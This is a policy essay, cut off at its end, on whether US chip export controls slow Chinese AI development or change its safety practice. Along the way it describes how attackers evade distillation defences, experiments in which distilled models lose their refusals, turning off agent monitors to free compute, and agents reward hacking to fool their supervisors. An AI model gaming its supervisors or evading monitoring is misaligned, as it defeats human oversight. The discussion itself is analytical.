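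None of this helps a follower overtake the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of his reasons was that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make Claude hard to surpass.

American companies have recently made their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk collection of outputs. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's own tests, attackers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures, and some already exist. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.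 Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

If these defences work, they could add more to the American lead than any recent change in the chip rules. They don't depend on export controls, but they make them more effective, because a developer that can't copy needs more chips of its own.

### Signs that the restrictions are working

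The best evidence that the chip shortage is affecting Chinese developers appeared in November 2026. Moonshot rents much of its compute abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027, and said capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. Moonshot also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

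Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would widen its gap with the American companies, but not double it. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, and that rises to six months if it releases one a year. So even if each new model came as close to the American ones as before, Moonshot would fall about three months further behind on average, and six months further just before each release. China as a whole would lose less, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

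Z.ai, one of those companies, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The new rule on rented chips could delay it until early 2027 or later. But a source attributed part of the existing delay to better American defences against distillation, which also slowed Moonshot. Both pressures rose in the same few months, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the think tank Brookings, expected distillation defences to matter sooner because they affect post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks after pretraining. He thought limits on rented chips would do more damage to the next generation of large pretraining runs, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

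The reports rely heavily on unnamed sources and describe expectations more than results. The new rule has not taken full effect, because existing suppliers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission. The Commerce Department will decide case by case. Developers are also adapting. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

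The mood in the industry is nevertheless gloomy. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, describing the combined pressure as a "total lockdown" in the short term. But companies that only build products on existing models have noticed little difference.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Many advanced chips reach Chinese developers despite the rules. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged this to legislators in Washington in December 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*). His admission carries some weight because Nvidia, which wants looser rules, has little to gain from drawing attention to illegal sales.

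Estimates of how much AI compute has been smuggled into China vary widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that the total through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated smuggling from both the supply side and the demand side. For the supply estimate, they added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Half of that came from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. They then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the demand estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell. The two estimates,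 about 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, but the first depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, which the researchers based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that the cases it found almost certainly understated the extent of the smuggling.

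Losing its smuggled chips, a third of its compute, would set China back by about two months. This estimate uses the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into months of progress and assumes that leading developers hold their share of the smuggled chips. Across Epoch's full range of estimates, the setback is between about one and four months. Better enforcement would therefore lengthen the American lead noticeably, but not dramatically.

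Renting chips abroad is easier than smuggling them in, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. Only the data and the finished model have to cross the border, and a developer can send the data over the internet or carry it by hand. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia chips there, planning to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

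A December 2026 opinion column in Hindustan Times called offshore access a deliberate trade-off rather than a loophole, saying it drew Chinese demand away from Chinese chipmakers and gave American intelligence a chance to observe the data going in and out. The US government could also cut off a rented chip later, which it can't do with a chip already in China. Under the new rule, the US gives up some of these advantages in return for a larger delay now.

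### Chips that Beijing turns away

Some of China's chip shortage comes from its own government's decisions. After Washington allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to resume in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it, and it later held up the H200 in the same way. According to Tom's Hardware, a company that obeyed both governments couldn't use an H200 anywhere, because US rules require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

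The American restrictions therefore account for only part of the compute that Chinese developers lack. Lifting them would also add fewer chips than the size of the Chinese market suggests, unless Beijing changed its mind. If it did, the effect could be large. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. By May the US government had approved less than a third of that number.

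### Does denial build a stronger Chinese chip industry?

Huang's main argument against the restrictions is that they help his Chinese competitors. In written remarks to Congress in December 2026, he warned that a complete ban on sales would push China to build up its own industry, ABC News reported. Others without Nvidia's financial interest have argued much the same. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that scarcity would increase Chinese investment and eventually let Huawei compete around the world. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, added that American chipmakers need foreign revenue to pay for their next products. In *Strategic Stalemates* (2026), the legal scholars Liu and Lee also concluded that export controls often make China more self-reliant.

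Restrictions on Nvidia's chips can help Huawei improve its own. A chip designer improves partly by selling chips, because sales fund the next design and demanding customers find faults in the software. When a Chinese developer can't get Nvidia's chips, Huawei gains a customer that it would probably have lost in open competition. Demand has shifted from Nvidia to Huawei, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are both working with Huawei. Analysts at Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years.

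China's treatment of the H20 and H200 suggests, though, that it would protect its chipmakers even without the restrictions. It was also investing heavily in semiconductors long before October 2022, and ITIF itself mentions state investment funds from 2014 and 2019. The restrictions may have sped up a policy that already existed, but lifting them wouldn't end it.

Huawei's bigger problem is supply. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, last updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, against 23 million for Nvidia.

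| Year | Huawei's compute output compared with Nvidia's | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Just under 4% | Includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| 2028 | About 1% | Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory only |
| 2028 | About 11% | Huawei also smuggles in ten times the domestic supply of memory |
| 2030 | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | Very fast growth in Chinese memory production |

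The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale to China in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis found earlier that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. Memory could still limit China's computing power, because a processor without enough of it is idle much of the time.

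Huawei's chips are also worse than Nvidia's. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's software is less mature too. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

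These forecasts could be too pessimistic about China. Huawei connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which partly makes up for its chips being weaker, and its new customers may help it fix its software faster. Other Chinese firms make AI chips, though they compete for the same scarce memory. According to a Brookings essay, Z.ai built GLM-5 entirely on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

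China already has enough domestic hardware for at least one very large training run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A run of 10^26 operations, five times as large as the biggest Chinese runs so far, would take about two weeks there at full speed, or seven weeks at a more realistic 30%. However, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and Huawei's chips would have to work together reliably for the entire run. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether they can.

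For now, the restrictions deny China more compute than they cause it to make. Huawei's entire 2026 output would provide less than a third of the compute of the three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' example, and Huawei would make much of that output even without the restrictions.

The comparison would look worse for the restrictions if China could buy the best chipmaking tools. Without ASML's most advanced scanners, Chinese factories fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. ITIF supports controls on those machines and prefers them to controls on chips because it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". But the two policies depend on each other. A ban on chips gives Chinese manufacturers customers they can't serve well without the banned tools and memory. If the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea stopped cooperating, the self-reliance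 objection would become much stronger.

### Why the date of dangerous AI matters

Even critics who expect China to catch up in chips usually expect it to take years, so whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose they keep China a year behind where it would otherwise have been until 2030, but also push it to build a chip industry that puts it half a year ahead of where it would have been from 2032 on. The restrictions would then have slowed China if AI first becomes able to cause a catastrophe in 2028, but sped it up if that happens in 2035.

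The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* calls this question the core of the debate. It argues that the controls could work if transformative AI arrives within two or three years, but that if it takes a decade or more, China will probably have its own chips by then. Epoch's forecasts show no sign of Huawei catching up before 2030, which suggests that the controls could hold China back for longer than two or three years. Chan expects the controls to widen the gap in the near term and later to leave China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

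Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued for looser controls on the grounds that AI progress had reached a plateau. It said that larger models were bringing only modest gains and that future progress would come from useful applications such as Anthropic's coding tool. Strict controls would then shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. It granted that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were imminent and needed chips that only the United States had.

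Progress did not plateau. Two months later, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can attack software on its own. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* called it the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. The model's abilities grew out of programming skill, which the earlier essay had treated as a mere application. Compute also still mattered, because developers had moved much of it from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where extra chips still improved models.

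The safety case for restrictions requires only that a model can do great harm, even if it isn't superintelligent. Although the absence of a plateau doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, models began to approach the ability to do great harm within months of the essay. 80,000 Hours estimates that China will match the capabilities of the most dangerous American model about six months later. If so, a three-month delay would make up about half of the time available for preparing defences.

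## Does a shortage of chips change a rival's safety practice?

A chip shortage slows Chinese developers, but the US chip rules don't require them to test models for dangerous abilities, keep model weights private or monitor what their agents do, no matter how many Nvidia chips they have. If the restrictions affect how carefully these developers work, they do so indirectly, by changing the resources they have and how much they gain by skipping precautions.

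Sun (2026) made a similar point about capability in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, arguing that export controls limit what goes into China's AI industry but can't change the subsidies and market rules that reward companies for obtaining strong models by any route.

Direct evidence about safety is limited. A good test would compare two groups of similar developers, only one of them short of chips, and count the checks each group ran before releasing a model. Chinese companies don't publish enough for this comparison, and they differ from American ones in many other ways. The available evidence consists of remarks by developers and specialists, some correlations, and a few laboratory experiments on distillation.

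### Computing power for tests and monitoring

Safety work needs chips too. Testing an agent can mean running it for hours on hundreds of tasks. A developer can also run a monitor, a second model that reads what the agent does and flags problems. The monitor uses chips for as long as the agent runs. If the monitor needs a tenth as much compute as the agent, switching it off lets the company serve about a tenth more customers. Doing so might tempt a company like Z.ai, which was reportedly restricting its customers' usage for lack of computing power, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

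The report is evidence of a chip shortage, but not of Z.ai cutting back on safety. A company can also protect its safety testing from a shortage. If it uses 2% of its compute for safety tests and then loses half its chips, it can run the same tests by raising the share to 4%. Whether it does depends on how much its managers care about the results.

The correlations give little support to the idea that a shortage of chips makes developers careless. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, xAI, which built the enormous Colossus 2 data centre, scored below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. The French company Mistral, which faces no American chip ban, came last. The grades partly measure disclosure, and Mistral is a small company, so they can't rule out that a chip shortage affects safety practice. But some of the missing precautions need almost no compute. Z.ai, DeepSeek and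 Alibaba had not published a safety framework, and writing one takes staff time and a decision about which risks are unacceptable.

### Pressure to release quickly

A shortage might also make companies hurry to release their models. A company earns nothing from a finished model during safety testing, and a competitor's better model may make it obsolete in the meantime. If scarce chips have made the model slow and expensive to train, the company has even more reason to start selling it.

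The quick releases by Chinese laboratories that ChinaTalk noted fit this idea, but this is only a correlation with other possible explanations. Any company that trails the leaders has to release its model while it is still impressive, and China's domestic market is crowded.

The events of November 2026 suggest the opposite effect. Tom's Hardware noted that the chip shortage had reportedly delayed Z.ai's releases. But a delay doesn't necessarily give testers more time. Suppose a company planned to finish training in October and release in November, but a shortage keeps it from finishing until January. Managers may cut the month of testing to a week to recover the lost time. If they don't, testers still have only a month with the finished model.

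To tell whether a chip shortage changes a rival's safety practice, outsiders would need to know when a model's training ended and what testers did before its release. Companies seldom publish these details, so the evidence so far shows more about how quickly they release models than about how carefully they test them.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

A chip shortage could push a rival to release its models with open weights, because other companies can then supply the chips to serve a popular model. Of the shortage's possible effects, this would matter most for misuse.

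Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Scientific American after the release of Kimi K3 that Chinese laboratories talk about their limited compute "all the time". He said it makes releasing open weights more attractive but doesn't fully explain why they do it. A small company such as Moonshot can gain influence through wide adoption even if it can't serve every user, while still selling access to its own service. *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also named chip limits as one influence on China's open approach, alongside sustained state support. These are informed judgements, based partly on what developers say about themselves.

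Chinese companies have plenty of other reasons to publish. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* says that close ties between Chinese universities and AI companies have brought academic habits of sharing into business, and calls openness a well-tested way to catch up. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, adds that openness wins attention for small laboratories, helps train engineers and weakens the advantage American companies hope to gain from their infrastructure spending.

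Customers also like open models. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, people adopted DeepSeek's models because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China said in The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that American companies lacked a good product for buyers who want a cheap model under their own control. Meta published the weights of its Llama models even though it had far more chips than Moonshot.

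Releasing open models is expensive, however. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model at around $200 million. By April 2026 Alibaba and Z.ai were keeping some of their leading models closed because they needed the income, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. Chips were still scarce at the time, so scarcity alone did not determine whether these companies kept their models open. A shortage can also push a company towards closed models, because expensive chips increase its need for paying customers.

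Alibaba's shift is still consistent with Chan's explanation. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can serve a closed model itself, which is harder for Moonshot. But the two companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of chips. The shortage probably encourages some smaller developers to publish models they might otherwise keep closed, while larger ones decide mainly on commercial and political grounds.

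### Copying abilities without the safeguards

A shortage of chips gives a company more reason to use distillation. This is a safety risk because the student model may learn its teacher's skills but not its refusals. Researchers have run experiments to test whether this happens.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments on student models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained these students on a teacher model's answers to harmless tasks. Across several model families, the students became better at following instructions but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and used automated judges to score the answers. They expect the same problem when developers retrain a whole model, though the size of the effect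 may differ.

A smaller experiment with medical models found a larger loss of safety. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers asked three models the same 50 harmful medical questions. After learning from its teacher, the student gave unsafe answers to 43 of them, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the model the student was made from. The teacher was far from safe itself, though, so the figures don't predict what would happen to a copy of Claude.

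Developers can avoid losing safety in distillation if they try. *SafeSteer* (2026) used distillation to pass on safety. The teacher model refused nearly everything, including 805 harmless requests, but the student learned its safety behaviour without learning to refuse harmless requests. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one of DeepSeek's smaller models became 25.3% safer after training on answers from an Alibaba model, but its reasoning got worse, as it did in every such pairing the researchers tried.

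These tests measure the causal effect of distillation on safety, but they don't show that a chip shortage causes companies to distil. Copying a strong model would save money even for a company with plenty of chips, and Sun leaves open whether Chinese developers do it because of state incentives or because American models are easy to access. A developer can also restore refusals afterwards with additional training, which takes far less compute than building the model.

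Other safeguards may matter more than refusals. ChinaTalk reports that about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies in its February 2026 disclosure came from a MiniMax campaign focused on coding agents. An agent that writes software well can also write attack software or help with AI research. A score for refusing medical questions is weak evidence of whether such an agent would stop when told to.

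### More dependence on the Chinese state

Sun's own argument is that when foreign chips are scarce, Chinese developers rely more on domestic ones, which local governments subsidise. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic AI chips, and 30% if it uses others. Hangzhou refunds 30% and 20% respectively. Companies that depend on this support have a reason to anticipate what officials want, including stronger models. They then copy American models, and Washington responds by tightening its controls, which makes the companies more dependent still.

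Sun argues that this cycle works only while domestic chips are good enough to train competitive models. Documented subsidies support this theory, but Sun doesn't test how much any company changed its behaviour. The government also has power over companies that don't need its chips. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus even though Manus had moved to Singapore and built its product on American models.

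The effect on safety would depend on what Beijing wanted. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed registration, which requires a company to submit a self-assessment of more than 100 pages. If officials added tests for weapons or loss of control, a company that depended on Beijing would have little choice but to run them. But it would also find it hard to refuse a request for faster progress or help with a military project. Its dependence could therefore reduce the risk of an accident while increasing the risk of deliberate harm by the state.

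### Time to learn from the leaders

The shortage could also help. It could leave fewer Chinese systems near a dangerous threshold even if developers didn't change their safety practices, and it could give those developers time to learn from American accidents, tests and published methods before their own models become as dangerous as American ones.

Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data is the best example so far, because it came after the British and American tests of K3. But this is one case, and the prospect of Chinese export rules may have influenced Moonshot as much as any warning from abroad.

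Most supporters of the restrictions want to use the time for other purposes. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, suggested in The Cipher Brief using it mainly to extend the American lead and strengthen supply chains and alliances, though he also mentioned shaping the governance of AI.

### Would selling chips freely help?

If scarcity encourages shortcuts, plentiful chips should remove some of the reasons for them. A company with enough hardware could run monitors on all its agents, serve a closed model to its customers, and train by trial and error instead of copying. But it could also use every new chip to build a stronger model, and unrestricted sales would not require any more caution than the current rules do.

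The simple formula for hazard shows how much more careful the company would have to become. Suppose that under the restrictions its capability is 0.8 and its safety controls remove half of the hazard, leaving 0.4. If free access to chips raises its capability to 1, the controls must remove 60% of the hazard to keep it at 0.4. Selling the company chips would then make it safer only if its controls removed more than 60%.

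There is little sign that a shortage of chips changes a rival's safety practice. American companies have had free access to chips, yet their safety practices range from Anthropic's to xAI's. Sun expects relaxed controls to give Chinese companies better hardware without changing their incentives. The looser policy of January 2026 might have tested this, but Beijing kept most of the approved H200 chips out of mainland China.

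As a compromise, Silicon Ranch suggested banning chip sales but letting Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, while watching for dangerous uses. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using and cut off a suspicious training run, but it can't easily tell whether the customer tests the resulting model properly. The newsletter conceded that Chinese companies and officials would probably find this condescending, and Washington's November 2026 rule on rented chips took the opposite approach.

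### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

The evidence from AI is so limited that earlier cases of rivals sharing or withholding technology are useful. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines the sharing of nuclear safety and security technology. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on this even during the Cold War, because an accidental or unauthorised explosion could threaten both.

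One of these technologies was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. It protects against a rogue officer or a thief. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Those locks couldn't stop a Soviet officer from firing a Soviet weapon, so the United States had a reason to want the Soviet Union to have locks too. American officials described the idea in public and to Soviet counterparts. They didn't have to hand over a weapon design, because Soviet engineers could build their own version once they understood the principle.

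Ding compares this episode, from 1961 to 1963, with three later ones. The United States withheld more complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, but shared it with Russia between 1994 and 2007. Politics matters in all these cases, but Ding argues that the technology does too. Engineers had built the later locks deep into the weapon, so a full explanation could reveal how the weapon worked. Much of the skill came from practice and was hard to put in writing. To pass it on without giving away secrets, experts on both sides had to work together and trust one another. American scientists had built up that trust with Russian scientists but had much less of it with Chinese scientists.

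Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the technology's complexity from everything else that differed. For example, accusations of Chinese espionage at American weapons laboratories soured relations in the late 1990s, and Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. But Ding's explanation fits the later history of civil nuclear cooperation with China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, recalls that China was a latecomer and eager to learn when this work began. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, although experts met unofficially at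 the centre in July 2026.

The nuclear cases support sharing safety devices with a rival, but they give no reason to sell it chips. A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, whereas the same chip can run a safety test or train a more dangerous model. A lock also wouldn't have stopped a Soviet leader who had decided to fire, just as an AI company's safety controls can't stop a government that means to do harm.

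### Spare parts for Iran's airliners

Iran shows what can happen when a country keeps using a dangerous technology but can't freely buy the equipment to maintain it. Decades of US sanctions have limited its airlines' access to new aircraft and parts. Bourse & Bazaar's *For Iranian Passengers, Old Planes and Few Parts* (2018) calculated that between 1997 and 2017, the death rate for air passengers was 5.5 times as high in Iran as in the rest of the world (1.89 deaths per million passenger journeys, against 0.34). Iran had 0.6% of the world's journeys and 6% of the accidents.

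A 2010 audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, found that Iranian airlines couldn't meet most of the agency's safety and maintenance standards, at least in part because they lacked access to newer aircraft, spare parts and after-sales service. A paper that Iran submitted to the agency, *ICAO Paradigm Shift Towards Civil Aviation Embargoes* (2022), cites a 2005 ICAO report with a similar finding. Iran's *Protecting International Civil Aviation from the Effects of Unilateral Economic Sanctions* (2025) adds lost insurance and the emigration of pilots and other specialists. Iran has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but the audit came from an international body.

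The death rate is weaker evidence than it looks. People died in Iranian air accidents in only nine of the 20 years, so a few crashes dominate the average. After one crash in February 2018, Iranians made up 45% of that year's air-crash deaths to date, according to IranWire's *Iran's Aviation Crisis* (2018). Iran was also under sanctions for the whole period, so the figures don't show how its airlines would have performed without sanctions.

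In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's regulators seen as factor in crashes*, an anonymous Iranian airline official blamed sanctions for many of the problems, but blamed mismanagement by the aviation authorities for most of them. Regulators bent the rules for airlines with political connections and kept fares so low that companies cut corners. The regulators had once withdrawn the licence of an airline called Aria because its fleet was outdated, then let it start again under a slightly different name. In July 2009 one of its planes caught fire on the runway, killing 16 people, including the managing director.

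The Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions* also blames the Iranian government. It says that officials and their relatives earned commissions by buying second-hand planes and parts through front companies, and that Iran repeatedly hesitated to request the licences the United States offered for safety equipment. However, the two explanations overlap, because a black market in aircraft parts would be far less profitable if airlines could order the parts from Boeing.

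Broader research supports both explanations. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* examined 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and found fewer accidents at profitable airlines and at those with qualified directors and stable leadership. *Do sanctions spell disaster?* looked at accidents more generally. It argues that sanctions should prevent some accidents by reducing economic activity, but that they also reduce companies' income, which leads them to spend less on safety. It found that accident damage rises under sanctions in countries that aren't democracies, and argues that democracies avoid the increase because voters can punish a government that neglects safety.

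Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, though the result above might lead readers to expect a worse one. Being able to buy foreign airliners and reactors may have helped. The record still shows that a government without competitive elections can run a dangerous industry carefully when it wants to.

A shortage of chips also differs from a shortage of spare parts because it may prevent a Chinese developer from building the more dangerous model at all. An Iranian airline that can't replace a worn part may keep flying the same plane with the same number of passengers. The closest AI equivalent of a missing spare part is a monitor that a company switches off to free up chips while its agents keep working.

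### Restricting chips while sharing safety methods

The precedents suggest that a country can withhold a general input from its rival and still offer help with safety, as the United States did with Iran. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, invited companies in its *Statement of Licensing Policy* to apply for permission to work on the safety of Iran's passenger aircraft. The policy covered the national carrier, Iran Air, but not other blacklisted airlines. A similar exception in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft safety* (2012) was still in the rules in February 2026. The licences didn't solve Iran's problem, partly because Iran was reluctant to ask for them. An offer of help does little if the rival has to apply to its opponent case by case and doesn't trust the answer.

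Silicon Ranch recommends the same combination for AI, comparing it to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on reactor safety and waste disposal. Different people can do the two jobs. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, can work on export controls while METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or Concordia AI talks to Chinese developers about safety. The newsletter admits that the restrictions make those talks somewhat harder.

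American researchers can share the simpler methods by publishing them, much as officials in the 1960s explained the idea of a weapons lock. A Chinese company can read how to filter training data and try it on its own model. Other methods are harder to share, like the complex nuclear technology of the 1990s. To check how well a company monitors its agents, for example, an outside expert might need to see its internal systems, which neither an American nor a Chinese company would readily show to a rival.

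The main objection to sharing safety methods with a rival is that some of them also make AI more capable, so sharing them could undo part of what the chip restrictions achieve.

| Method | What it does for safety | Could it also help the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material from training data | The model knows less that an attacker could use | Hardly: it lowered K3.1 Pro's score on hacking tasks |
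| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Makes casual misuse harder | Slightly: similar training teaches a model to follow instructions |
| Preventing reward hacking | Agents cheat their supervisors less | Yes: an agent that stops faking its results does better work |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Shows when to hold a model back | Yes, if the developer uses the test tasks as training exercises |
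| Protecting weights from theft | Keeps criminals from copying the model | It doesn't improve the model, but it also keeps out American spies |

The objection is strong for detailed test tasks in biology or cyberattacks, though experts could share general procedures or results without revealing the tasks. It is weaker for reward hacking, because DeepSeek already works on the problem and American companies publish some of their research. Withholding a method that a rival is likely to find anyway gains little time, and in the meantime the rival's agents are more likely to go out of control.

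Sharing safety methods also doesn't give a company a reason to use them. The methods that are safest to share, such as data filtering, often make a model less capable, and a developer already behind because it lacks chips may be the least willing to accept that loss. Moonshot did accept it with K3.1 Pro, without any American offer of help.

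## Does a larger lead make the leading country more careful?

A chip shortage seems to have little effect on how carefully Chinese developers work, so the safety case for restrictions depends heavily on how American developers use their lead. Supporters expect a longer lead to relieve the competitive pressure that people inside the companies complain about. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. Their letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind could spend part of that year on tests and still stay ahead.

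### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

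Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader's is higher than the second team's by an amount D. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the second team has two options:

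- It can let the leader win. If there is no disaster, it gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its expected payoff is then almost s − D.

The second team does better by overtaking if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. If the leader is any safer than D/e, the second team has a reason to cut corners and win. Being less safe than D/e would only make a disaster more likely, because the leader already wins at D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

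With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. If chip restrictions double the lead to 0.4, its safety doubles to 0.8 and the chance of a disaster falls from 60% to 20%. But if the restrictions also raise enmity to 1, safety returns to 0.4 and the chance of a disaster returns to 60%.

In this model, restrictions help only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase enmity. If enmity is already high, it can't rise much further. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25. If the lead doubles and enmity rises to its maximum of 1, safety still improves to 0.4. So if Washington and Beijing already see each other's victory as a near-disaster, there is less reason to worry that restrictions will embitter them further.

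The model has a single winner, and the loser's AI never runs. Real companies release new AI systems every few months, and a system that arrives second can still do harm. The model also assumes that everyone suffers equally in a disaster, which fits losing control of an AI better than an attack by one state on another. Finally, it assumes that every precaution slows development, which is true of waiting for test results but less true of work that makes a system both safer and more useful.

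A more basic limitation is that the leader in the model can use its lead only for safety, and gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company can use a lead to win customers, earn more or get further ahead. The formula D/e therefore gives the most caution a leader can take and still win, which may be much more than it chooses.

### Luck, secrecy and desperate laggards

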